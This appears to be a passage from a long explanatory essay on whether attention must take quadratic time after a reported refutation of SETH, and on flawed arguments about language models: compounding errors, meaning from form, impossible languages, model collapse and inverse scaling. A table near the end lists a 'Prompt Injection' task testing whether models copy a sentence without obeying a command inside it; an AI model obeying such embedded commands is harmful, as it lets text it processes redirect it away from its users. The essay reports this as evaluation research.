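For attention, that other problem is satisfiability: deciding whether *N* variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. A clause looks like "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and in *k*-SAT each clause mentions at most *k* variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ᴺ steps. Around 2000, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH), which is that no method does much better for every *k*: for any fixed ε > 0, there is some *k* for which *k*-SAT cannot be solved in time 2^((1−ε)N).

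The *Orthogonal Vectors* problem links satisfiability to attention. The task is to decide, given two lists of *n* vectors of 0s and 1s, whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second never have a 1 in the same position. Checking all pairs takes about *n*² comparisons. The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture is that no method can solve the problem in time *n*^(2−ε) for any fixed ε > 0, even if the vectors have only a constant times log *n* entries.

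Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, gives a small example of the link between satisfiability and Orthogonal Vectors. Take a formula with variables x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂ and three clauses. Split the variables into two halves, list every assignment of each half, and turn each into a vector with one entry per clause. The entry is 0 if that half alone makes the clause true, and 1 if it does not. Three of the eight vectors are:

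| Half-assignment | x₁ or y₁ | not x₁ or y₂ | x₂ or not y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ false, x₂ true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y₁ true, y₂ false | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y₁ false, y₂ false | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The vectors in the top two rows have no column where both are 1, so together their half-assignments satisfy every clause. The top and bottom rows both have a 1 in the first column because neither half-assignment makes "x₁ or y₁" true.

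With *N* variables, each list has about *n* = 2^(N/2) vectors. A method that solved Orthogonal Vectors in time *n*^1.9 would therefore solve *k*-satisfiability in time about 2^(0.95N). If it did so for every *k*, SETH would be false.

A fast method for attention would in turn solve Orthogonal Vectors. The vectors of one list serve as queries, and the negatives of the other list's vectors serve as both keys and values. A query then scores 0 with a key if the original vectors are orthogonal and −1 or less otherwise. Multiplying all the scores by a large factor puts nearly all the attention weight on the highest ones. The inner product of a query with its attention output is a weighted average of its original scores. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, show that this average is below the highest score by at most ln *n* divided by the factor.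 With a million vectors, a factor of 56 keeps the gap below a quarter, so rounding the average shows whether any key scored 0.

### What the theorems cover

Four papers used SETH to prove worst-case quadratic lower bounds of this kind. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, proved them for several forms of attention. Alman and Song (2023) found how large the numbers in the queries and keys must be for attention to become hard. Alman and Yu (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, proved that some tasks need quadratic time on any architecture. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, extended the bounds to much shorter vectors.

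| Paper | Assumption | What takes quadratic time | Accuracy required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duman Keles and colleagues | SETH | Attention, if *d* grows faster than log *n* | Exact, or approximate within a set error |
| Alman and Song | SETH | Attention, if *d* is about log *n* and entries are about √(log *n*) or larger | Error that shrinks as a power of 1/*n* |
| Alman and Yu | SETH | Finding the most or least similar pair among *n* documents, by any method | The best pair, or one within a set factor of it |
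| Gupta and colleagues | SETH | Attention, even if *d* grows more slowly than log log *n* | Approximate within a set additive error |

In every row about attention, *d* grows with *n*. But a particular model has a fixed *d*, and for fixed *d* some methods take less than quadratic time. Gupta and colleagues found one that takes about *n*^(2−1/d), and Huang and Chen reduced this to nearly linear time for *d* = 2 or 3 and about *n*^(4/3) for *d* = 4 or 5. The advantage shrinks quickly as *d* rises. At *d* = 64, which many language models use, Huang and Chen's exponent is about 1.94. For a text of a million tokens, that would reduce the time by a factor of about 2.3, but the formula leaves out other factors that depend on *d* and could easily outweigh the saving.

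### Why faster attention methods do not contradict the theorems

Developers have used forms of attention that need less computation without refuting SETH. In Longformer, for example, each token attends mostly to its neighbours. With a window of 500 tokens, it computes about 500*n* scores instead of *n*². Its output differs from that of full attention, so it doesn't contradict the limit on computing full attention. FlashAttention computes the same output as the standard method and uses less memory, but it still compares every query with every key.

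Other methods approximate attention, some with proven guarantees. The simplest illustration of how they work drops the exponential and uses the score itself as the weight. The sum over all keys of (q·kⱼ)vⱼ then equals q multiplied by a sum that involves only keys and values. The network can compute that sum once and reuse it for every query, so the total time grows linearly with *n*. Duman Keles and colleagues proved that this works when the weight is any fixed polynomial in the score.

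When all the scores are small, a polynomial with few terms closely approximates the exponential, so the same trick computes attention quickly and accurately. Alman and Song proved that this works as long as the entries of the queries and keys grow more slowly than √(log *n*). Above that size, their lower bound applies. Huang and Chen point out that methods such as KDEformer and HyperAttention also have guarantees only for inputs that meet certain conditions. A theorem about the worst case at high accuracy does not rule out a fast method that is slightly inaccurate or needs well-behaved inputs.

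Alman and Yu's result is harder to avoid because it applies to every way of doing a task. Each document can be represented by a vector that records which key words it contains. Two documents with no key word in common have orthogonal vectors and a similarity of zero, so a program that always finds the least similar pair also solves Orthogonal Vectors. If that problem needs quadratic time, no faster model can do the task on all large inputs, whether it uses attention, recurrent layers or something else. Writing out intermediate steps does not help, because the bound applies to the total time, including the time spent writing. A single attention unit with simple weights can do the threshold version of the task, which is to decide whether any pair's similarity is above (or below) a given value.

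Still, few people ask a chatbot to compare every pair in a huge collection of documents. Alman and Yu acknowledge that most proposed replacements for attention come with experiments showing little loss of accuracy on certain tasks. Their theorem is consistent with those experiments, and it does not estimate how often ordinary use requires comparing all pairs without appearing to.

### The refutation of SETH

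On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that SETH is false, along with the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is that 3-SAT takes time 2^(cN) for some fixed *c* > 0. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. OpenAI's algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a *k*-SAT formula, for any fixed *k*, in time

2^O(N log log N / √(log N))

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. The exponent divided by *N* shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cN) for every positive *c*. This is much more than refuting SETH required. An algorithm that took time 2^(0.99N) for every *k* would have been enough.

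A proof assistant checked a version with a slightly weaker bound, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an even simpler one.

The new algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to trying every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, traced the constants through the proof for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, and found that it guarantees no improvement on exhaustive search until the formula's size is a number with more than a billion binary digits. But SETH was a claim about what happens as *N* grows without limit, so an algorithm that helps only at such sizes is enough to refute it.

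In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), writing as the MIT Hardness Group, reconsidered the hundreds or thousands of results that assumed ETH. Their conclusion was very different from that of a *WIRED* headline, which declared "decades of computer science research 'irrelevant'". They returned to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT cannot be solved in time 2^(N^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithm does not refute this claim, because the exponent in its running time, *N* log log *N* / √(log *N*), eventually exceeds *N*^(1−ε) for every fixed ε > 0.

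Many of the old bounds still hold under the older hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent. Under ETH, for example, no method could decide whether three colours are enough to colour a graph of *n* points in time 2^(o(n)), where o(n) is anything that grows more slowly than *n*. Under the older hypothesis, no method can do it in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. These bounds are less precise because the older hypothesis cannot be used to distinguish an exponent of *n* from one of *n* log *n*.

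This rescue does not extend to the claim that attention needs quadratic time. A subquadratic method would imply an algorithm that solves satisfiability in a time such as 2^(0.95N), which the Satisfiability Hypothesis allows. The new satisfiability algorithms are already faster than that for large enough *N*.

### What still supports the quadratic bound

The theorems in the four papers assume SETH, and with SETH false they no longer give any reason to believe that the computations take quadratic time. The conclusion may still be true, as Lance Fortnow pointed out about all such results in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Nobody has refuted the claim that attention needs quadratic time.

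The new algorithms do not provide a fast method for attention, because the proofs run in only one direction. A fast algorithm for attention would give one for Orthogonal Vectors, which would give one for satisfiability, but a fast satisfiability algorithm does not give either of the other two. The new algorithm's guarantee also does not apply to an Orthogonal Vectors problem written as a formula. The guarantee is for clauses of fixed length, whereas a clause that singles out one of *n* vectors must mention about log *n* variables. Breaking the clauses into short ones adds so many variables that the saving disappears.

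The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture was still open in November 2026, according to Chukhin's *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026). The best known algorithm takes time *n*^(2−1/O(log c)) for vectors with *c* log *n* entries. This is less than quadratic for any fixed *c*, but the exponent approaches 2 as *c* grows, as the conjecture requires. Anyone who accepts the conjecture can still accept the lower bounds derived from it. Huang and Chen state their lower bound under this conjecture, and it covers every reasonable case in which *d* grows with *n*, however slowly.

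Other hypotheses about satisfiability could replace SETH. One concerns formulas with clauses of any length, and Brunner and colleagues report that it remains open. The construction with two half-assignments works for those formulas too, so the hypothesis implies that Orthogonal Vectors is hard, at least for fairly long vectors. Zhou derives a similar result from a hypothesis about a special family of formulas whose clauses lengthen as the number of variables grows. That hypothesis dates only from 2026, so few people have had time to try to refute it. It also does not by itself imply hardness for vectors as short as those in Alman and Song's theorem.

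There is also some direct evidence. Chukhin proved, without relying on any hypothesis, that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with any fixed number of layers need nearly *n*² gates to solve Orthogonal Vectors, if the number of entries in each vector is at least some fixed power of log *n*. But such circuits also cannot compute parity efficiently, which ordinary programs do easily, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary programs.

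The main reason to believe the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture is that decades of attempts have failed to refute it. Theorists had long trusted a similar conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, on similar evidence. In autumn 2026, Anthropic refuted it with an algorithm that takes time *n*^1.9992, and also found a faster method for finding shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, then refuted a generalisation of the 3SUM conjecture for every odd number of summands. None of these results implies a faster algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors, but people should be less confident in that conjecture than they were a year earlier.

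Disproving it might make little practical difference. For a billion numbers, going from *n*² to *n*^1.9992 reduces the work by less than 2%, even if the new method has no extra overhead. An equally small improvement for Orthogonal Vectors would refute the conjecture and remove another support for the quadratic bound, but running a transformer would take as much computation as before.

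## Why do short arguments that a method cannot work go wrong?

The theorems about attention state the hypothesis they depend on, so when SETH was refuted, researchers could see which results were no longer supported. Shorter arguments often leave out a premise, sometimes because it seems too obvious to mention. Four well-known examples concern meaning, compounding errors, impossible languages and model collapse. Each makes a sound point, but people have drawn conclusions from it that depend on the missing premise.

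### Errors that compound

An *autoregressive* language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that such models are "doomed". He reasoned that if any given token has probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, a text of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. In posts that the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun added that training can reduce *e* but cannot eliminate the problem, and that solving it would require models that are not autoregressive. He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun Calls Auto-Regressive LLMs Doomed at NYU Seminar*.

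Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, writes out the premises:

- The error probability is the same at every position.
- Errors are independent of each other.
- Nothing later in the text repairs an error.

LeCun was open about the independence of errors, which he called "a very strong assumption" in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He did not mention repair, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose *e* is 1%, and compare a model that never repairs its errors with one that immediately notices and fixes 95% of them, which lowers the effective rate to 0.05%:

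| Length in tokens | Chance of a correct text, no repairs | Chance of a correct text, 95% repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 61% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.7% |

Fixing a constant share of errors immediately only postpones the decline, but the decline stops if a text can recover at any later point. Suppose a text that is on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, and a text that has gone wrong has a 19% chance of recovering at each further token. In the long run, 95% of texts are on track at any moment, whether they are 1,000 tokens long or a million. At that level, out of every 100 texts, an average of 0.95 go wrong at each token and 0.95 recover.

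One side of a forum debate, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, gives a reason to think that models could not recover from mistakes. Its example is a chess chatbot that wrongly writes that the queen has been captured. Chess books don't contain this mistake, so a model trained to imitate them has seen no examples of how to continue after it. The model continues as if the mistake were true and drifts further from sensible play. The other side replied that models can already write down a wrong answer, notice the problem and revise it, so the probability of error can fall as a text gets longer.

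*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the argument formally and states the missing premise. It assumes that adding tokens to two texts never brings them closer together. If so, later tokens cannot undo an error. The assumption is true if distance means the number of tokens that differ. But a proof with an error, a correction and a valid ending differs from the ideal proof in many tokens and still reaches the right conclusion.

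### What happens on long tasks

Errors did accumulate in earlier models. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that the extra errors caused by feeding a model its own output grew almost linearly with the length of the text. When the model always chose the most probable token, this effect increased its errors by over 70%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative later test, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each with a number. At each turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

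The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this happened in larger models too. LeCun's formula overestimated the accuracy of these models because one error made others more likely.

The same experiment gave a very different result for the Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer. Although these models are also autoregressive, they were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the training rewards success rather than a plausible continuation, and the model's input no longer includes its reasoning from earlier turns.

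They also measured how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond six steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 steps and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's result would require an error rate of about one per 10,000 steps. However, the task is artificial, and a model could do some of the additions in parallel.

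Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested LeCun's formula, which assumes a constant, independent error rate, on eight repetitive tasks such as arithmetic and reversing lists, using three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted the data poorly. Their own formula usually fitted well, although it failed completely on one task. It assumes that small inaccuracies in attention add up until they cross a threshold, so accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and then falls as a power of the length. In a typical case, doubling an already very long task divides the accuracy by about four, so 1% becomes 0.25%. Under LeCun's formula, doubling the length squares the accuracy, so 1% becomes 0.01%. Raju and Netrapalli's formula still predicts failure on long enough tasks of this type, but a much more gradual one.

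Another reply to LeCun is weaker. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that only 5% to 10% of tokens are hard enough to matter, so the relevant count is much smaller than *n*. But if that share stays constant, the number of hard tokens still grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the chance of a correct text still shrinks exponentially. The reply works only if the share falls as texts get longer. Arbuzov and colleagues assume it does, and acknowledge that nobody has measured the quantities in their model together.

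### Longer tasks and outside checks

Even if errors are permanent, LeCun's conclusion also requires that *e* cannot keep falling. Sinha and colleagues point out that small gains in accuracy greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has an even chance of completing 693. The formula implies a maximum length only if *e* has a lower limit above zero.

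METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported steady exponential growth in this horizon. In March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few test tasks were that long. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that this progress was also becoming harder to measure. By then, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

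A falling *e* would also make the time horizon grow, so that growth does not by itself refute the formula. A better test is how quickly tasks become harder for a given set of models as the tasks get longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If the number of tokens grew in proportion to human time, LeCun's formula would predict that a model with a 50% success rate at 2 minutes would succeed only 0.003% of the time at 30. Human time is a rough substitute for the number of tokens, but the discrepancy is very large. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time.

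A system can also repair errors from outside the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs that takes just over a million moves with 20 disks. The system gave each move to a fresh set of model runs, discarded answers that showed signs of confusion, and counted the rest as votes until one answer was ahead by a set number. Suppose each vote is wrong 1% of the time, independently, and always in the same way. If an answer needs a four-vote lead to win, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves, so the system has roughly a 99% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. Without voting, the same model would be very unlikely to make even the first thousand moves correctly.

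Voting and checking help only if errors differ between attempts or a check can detect them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. This might be because errors are harder to notice in such work, but it might also be because developers find it harder to train models on tasks with no automatic check.

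LeCun's algebra is correct, but the measurements do not support his general conclusion, because models that write one token at a time can recover from errors, and the systems around them can catch many of the errors that remain.

### Meaning and performance

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that predicting text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Their first stated premise is that meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, such as an object or a speaker's intention. Their second is that the training text contains only the *form* of language, meaning the words themselves. They concluded that a system exposed only to words cannot learn how words relate to the rest of the world.

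In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), a critique of researchers who understate what language systems can do, Bowman accepts this argument under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not all. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends a different definition, in which much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts. Text contains a lot of evidence about these relations. For example, "widow" appears in sentences that connect it with marriage, death and inheritance.

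Bowman also explains that the original definition implies little about behaviour. If a translation program learned a detailed internal model of the world entirely from text and consulted it when translating, it would have no access to meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, however good its translations were. The conclusion that it must translate badly depends on a further premise, that good translation requires meaning in that sense, and the argument gives no reason to believe this.

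Bender and Koller do predict performance in their best-known illustration. An octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate one of them by studying their messages. The other islander then writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller expected it to be no help. An octopus that had read only two people's messages might well fail, but a language model is trained on a vast amount of text, including plenty of advice about bears. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning does not settle whether that is enough to give a helpful answer.

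Other researchers cited the paper as if it had settled such questions. Bowman quotes Utama and colleagues (2020), who cited the paper for the claim that language models do well on tests by exploiting biased patterns in the data. This claim is about what particular models do, and only experiments could establish it. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) cited the impossibility of learning meaning from form to motivate a new training technique, but their technique also used only form, so if the argument is right, it could not have solved the problem either.

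The argument also does not cover models that learn from images or models whose further training links text to other kinds of output. So the claim about form and meaning holds for anyone who accepts the definition, but its supposed consequences for performance never had support.

### Possible and impossible languages

Noam Chomsky's criticism of language models is easier to test. In a 2023 newspaper essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, he and two co-authors wrote that such programs learn humanly impossible languages just as easily as humanly possible ones. An *impossible language* has rules that, according to Chomsky's theory, no child could acquire naturally. Human grammars group words into phrases, so a language would be impossible if it had a rule that counted words instead. For example, the rule might put "not" in one position if the sentence has an even number of words and in another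 if the number is odd.

The essay argues that models learn both kinds equally well, so they do not have the human faculty of language and may not be intelligent at all. It included no experiment to support the first claim. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested that first claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered a body of English text by, for example, shuffling the words, reversing them or adding rules that depend on counting, and trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each version. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, and the most disordered versions were the hardest to learn.

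Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, ran a similar test with two architectures and two sets of sentences, expecting to find no difference between possible and impossible languages. For GPT-2, reversing the sentences raised the final loss to as much as 2.25 times its value on normal English. The even-or-odd rule for negation made learning clearly harder on simple, computer-generated sentences, but hardly any harder on more natural text. The LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, learned all the versions about equally well.

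Wang and Ma trained only one model per condition, so some of the differences they found might come from the random starting weights. Reversal is a doubtful example of an impossible rule, because reversed English keeps the words of each phrase together. A higher loss shows that a language is harder for the model, whereas Chomsky's theory says children cannot acquire such languages at all.

Kallini and colleagues' result may not extend to other languages either. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Imry Ziv and colleagues repeated the comparison with more languages and alterations. In most cases, GPT-2 learned a language and its impossible counterpart equally easily. So the claim that models do not favour possible languages is false for some alterations of English but seems about right for many other language pairs, at least for one small model.

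Even if models easily learned every impossible language, that would matter mainly to linguists. A theory of human language should explain why children learn some grammars and not others, and a system that learns all of them equally well does not explain this. But this does not mean the system uses English badly, just as a person who learned to speak backwards English as well would not speak English any worse.

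### Refitting a bell curve

*Model collapse* is the deterioration of models that train on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues brought the idea to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. Many people then argued that future models would collapse because they would train on the internet, which was filling with AI-written text.

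Shumailov and colleagues illustrate the effect with a bell curve, a very simple generative model. In an example with 100 random measurements per round, the first sample comes from a bell curve with centre 0 and width (standard deviation) 1. The centre and width of this sample define a second curve. The old measurements are then discarded, a third curve is fitted to 100 new ones drawn from the second curve, and the process repeats.

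Each fit is slightly wrong, and the next generation has no way to know it. The centre wanders, typically moving by a tenth of the current width in each generation. The width also tends to shrink. An estimate of the variance (the square of the width) is right on average, but successive errors multiply, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. With 100 measurements per generation, the typical width after a given number of refits is:

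| Refits | Typical width |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 |

Rare values disappear first. Samples from a narrowed curve contain no sign that it was ever wider, so later generations cannot restore what earlier ones lost. Larger samples slow the process. With 10,000 measurements per generation, it takes about 100 times as many refits to lose the same share of the width.

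Shumailov and colleagues found a similar decline in a language model with 125 million weights when they fine-tuned it in repeated rounds, each time on text generated by the previous round's model. When they kept 10% of the original human-written data in each round, the decline was minor. People who make the popular argument assume that synthetic data replace the original data, but old books and web pages still exist after a new model comes out.

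### Keeping the original data

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues examined that assumption in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In their version, each generation adds its output to a pool that includes the original data, and the next model trains on the whole pool.

The bell curve shows why this helps. When the second batch of 100 measurements joins the first, it makes up half of the pool, so an error in its centre moves the overall centre only half as far. The third batch has a third of the influence, the fourth a quarter, and so on. Because the errors are independent, their squares add up, and the expected squared error of the centre is at most the first generation's error multiplied by

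1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If each generation replaces the last, every term in the sum is 1, and the error grows without limit. After 100 generations, the expected squared error is 1 with replacement and about 0.016 with accumulation. With accumulation, the variance never loses more than 2% of its original value on average.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same bound for linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight-line relationship to data. They then trained small language models on children's stories, and also trained models that generate molecules and images. Performance got worse over the generations when new data replaced the old data, but not when new data was added to it.

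Their set-up is also unrealistic, because the hundredth model trains on 100 times as much data as the first. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Joshua Kazdan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, still let synthetic and real data accumulate but trained each model on a random sample of constant size. Performance declined, but slowly and without the runaway deterioration that replacement causes.

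In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved that, for a type of regression, even one synthetic example in a thousand can cause collapse, which seems to contradict Gerstgrasser's result. By collapse, they meant that adding more data of the same mixture eventually stops improving the model. For example, if 0.1% of measurements come from a faulty source that reads 1 unit too high, the average will be 0.001 too high, and adding more measurements in the same proportion will not correct it. This error does not grow from one generation to the next, so both theorems can be true.

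In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that the most alarming predictions depend on conditions that real training does not meet. A permanent error of 0.1% might still matter to a developer who is spending a great deal on small improvements. The size of the error in practice depends on how much synthetic text enters the training data and how well developers filter it. For example, a filter that rejects programs that fail their tests adds information that the earlier model's output did not contain. The bell curve and regression theorems above do not account for this added information.

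## Do failures of small or old models carry over to later ones?

Claims based on experiments can also lack a reason to think that larger or newer models will behave like the ones tested, and such models have often behaved differently.

### Old results cited as current ones

Bowman's critique of understated claims, which appeared at a conference in May 2022, is now a historical record of this problem. Its clearest example is a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They took SQuAD, a test in which a program answers questions about a passage, and automatically altered the examples in ways that fooled many of the best programs but not people. Bowman set the 2017 scores beside those of two later models (100 is perfect):

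| Test | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| First altered version | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| Second altered version | 50 | 72 | 77 |

XLNet still scored 20 points lower on the first altered test than on the original, but the shortfall from a perfect score had halved in two years. Jia and Liang's programs learned the task from scratch, whereas BERT and XLNet had first trained on large amounts of other text. Bowman found widely cited papers from 2020 that still used the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

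Research on a model's weaknesses also takes time. Bowman checked a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained language models. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which dates from autumn 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper analysing it was nearly three years. The median was two years at another conference later in 2021.

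Ten papers are a small sample, but a lag of that length can matter a lot. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model with a nearly identical design, reached 96%. Anyone reviewing the literature at that time would have found successes of the newest models alongside failures of much older ones.

Some tests also make a failure look more general than it is. Their writers keep only the questions a chosen model gets wrong, so the model scores zero however good it is, and similar models also do badly. Bowman found a 2020 paper that cited such results as evidence that language models ignore negation.

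### A prize for tasks that larger models do worse

Developers often train several sizes of the same model in nearly the same way, so size can be studied separately from date. Larger models usually do better. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find exceptions. Each entry needed at least 300 test questions and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on them. The organisers then tried the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants could not tailor their questions to the quirks of one series. They also paid people to check the answers.

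Eleven of the 99 entries won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers gave no second or grand prize, because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would have serious consequences in real use.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven winning tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion weights and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each model size (in billions of weights). For Prompt Injection, it gives the loss instead, where lower is better.

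| Task | What the model must do | 1 | 8 | 62 | 540 | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples that mostly share one answer | 22 | 40 | 45 | 91 | Rising |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | 47 | 20 | 45 | 88 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | 41 | 38 | 27 | 60 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument of the form "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | 100 | 0 | 58 | 76 | U-shaped |
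| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its errors | 93 | 73 | 77 | 83 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | 55 | 34 | 31 | 40 | U-shaped |
| Negation QA | Answer a question containing "not" | 44 | 46 | 29 | 40 | U-shaped |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462 | 72 | 65 | 57 | 44 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds new information | 50 | 50 | 36 | 37 | Inverse |
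| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | Copy a sentence without obeying a command inside it | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |

Seven of the eleven trends therefore no longer pointed down at the largest size. Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. For example, one question in Negation QA asks what a beagle is *not* a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". In their explanation, a small model cannot handle the format and guesses, so it is right about half the time. A larger model connects beagles with dogs but misses the "not", so it answers "dog" and scores below chance. A still larger model takes the "not" into account and answers "pigeon". If this is right, the initial fall in the score is not a loss of ability, because the small model was only guessing.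 Wei and colleagues call the explanation speculative and did not test it.

An upward turn in scores also does not mean that a model has mastered the task. The largest model beat the smallest on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs. The smallest model's perfect score on Modus Tollens probably means little, since the right answer to every question was "Yes".

### What became of the inverse trends

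On the four tasks where larger models still did worse, the results depended on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, all four trends became flat or U-shaped. With an example that included written reasoning, the largest model's score on Into the Unknown rose from 37% to 83%. On Pattern Match Suppression, however, the 8-billion-weight model scored 87% with written reasoning, while the 540-billion-weight model scored only 52%.

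McKenzie and colleagues also obtained some results for GPT-4, which did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra but scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the prize tasks. Allowing these models to reason for longer mostly raised their accuracy or left it unchanged, but the paper also presents new tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate.

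Researchers still find inverse scaling, where larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse on 7.7% of benchmark problems, and attributes this to prompting rather than to a limit on what the models can do. The effect on those problems was very large, but some of that is expected because the problems were selected for larger models doing worse on them. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) partly avoids this problem by checking whether the result repeats across model families. Among models that handle images and text, it found 13 types of task, including jigsaws and spotting forged images, on which a larger model did worse than a smaller one in at least three of four families.

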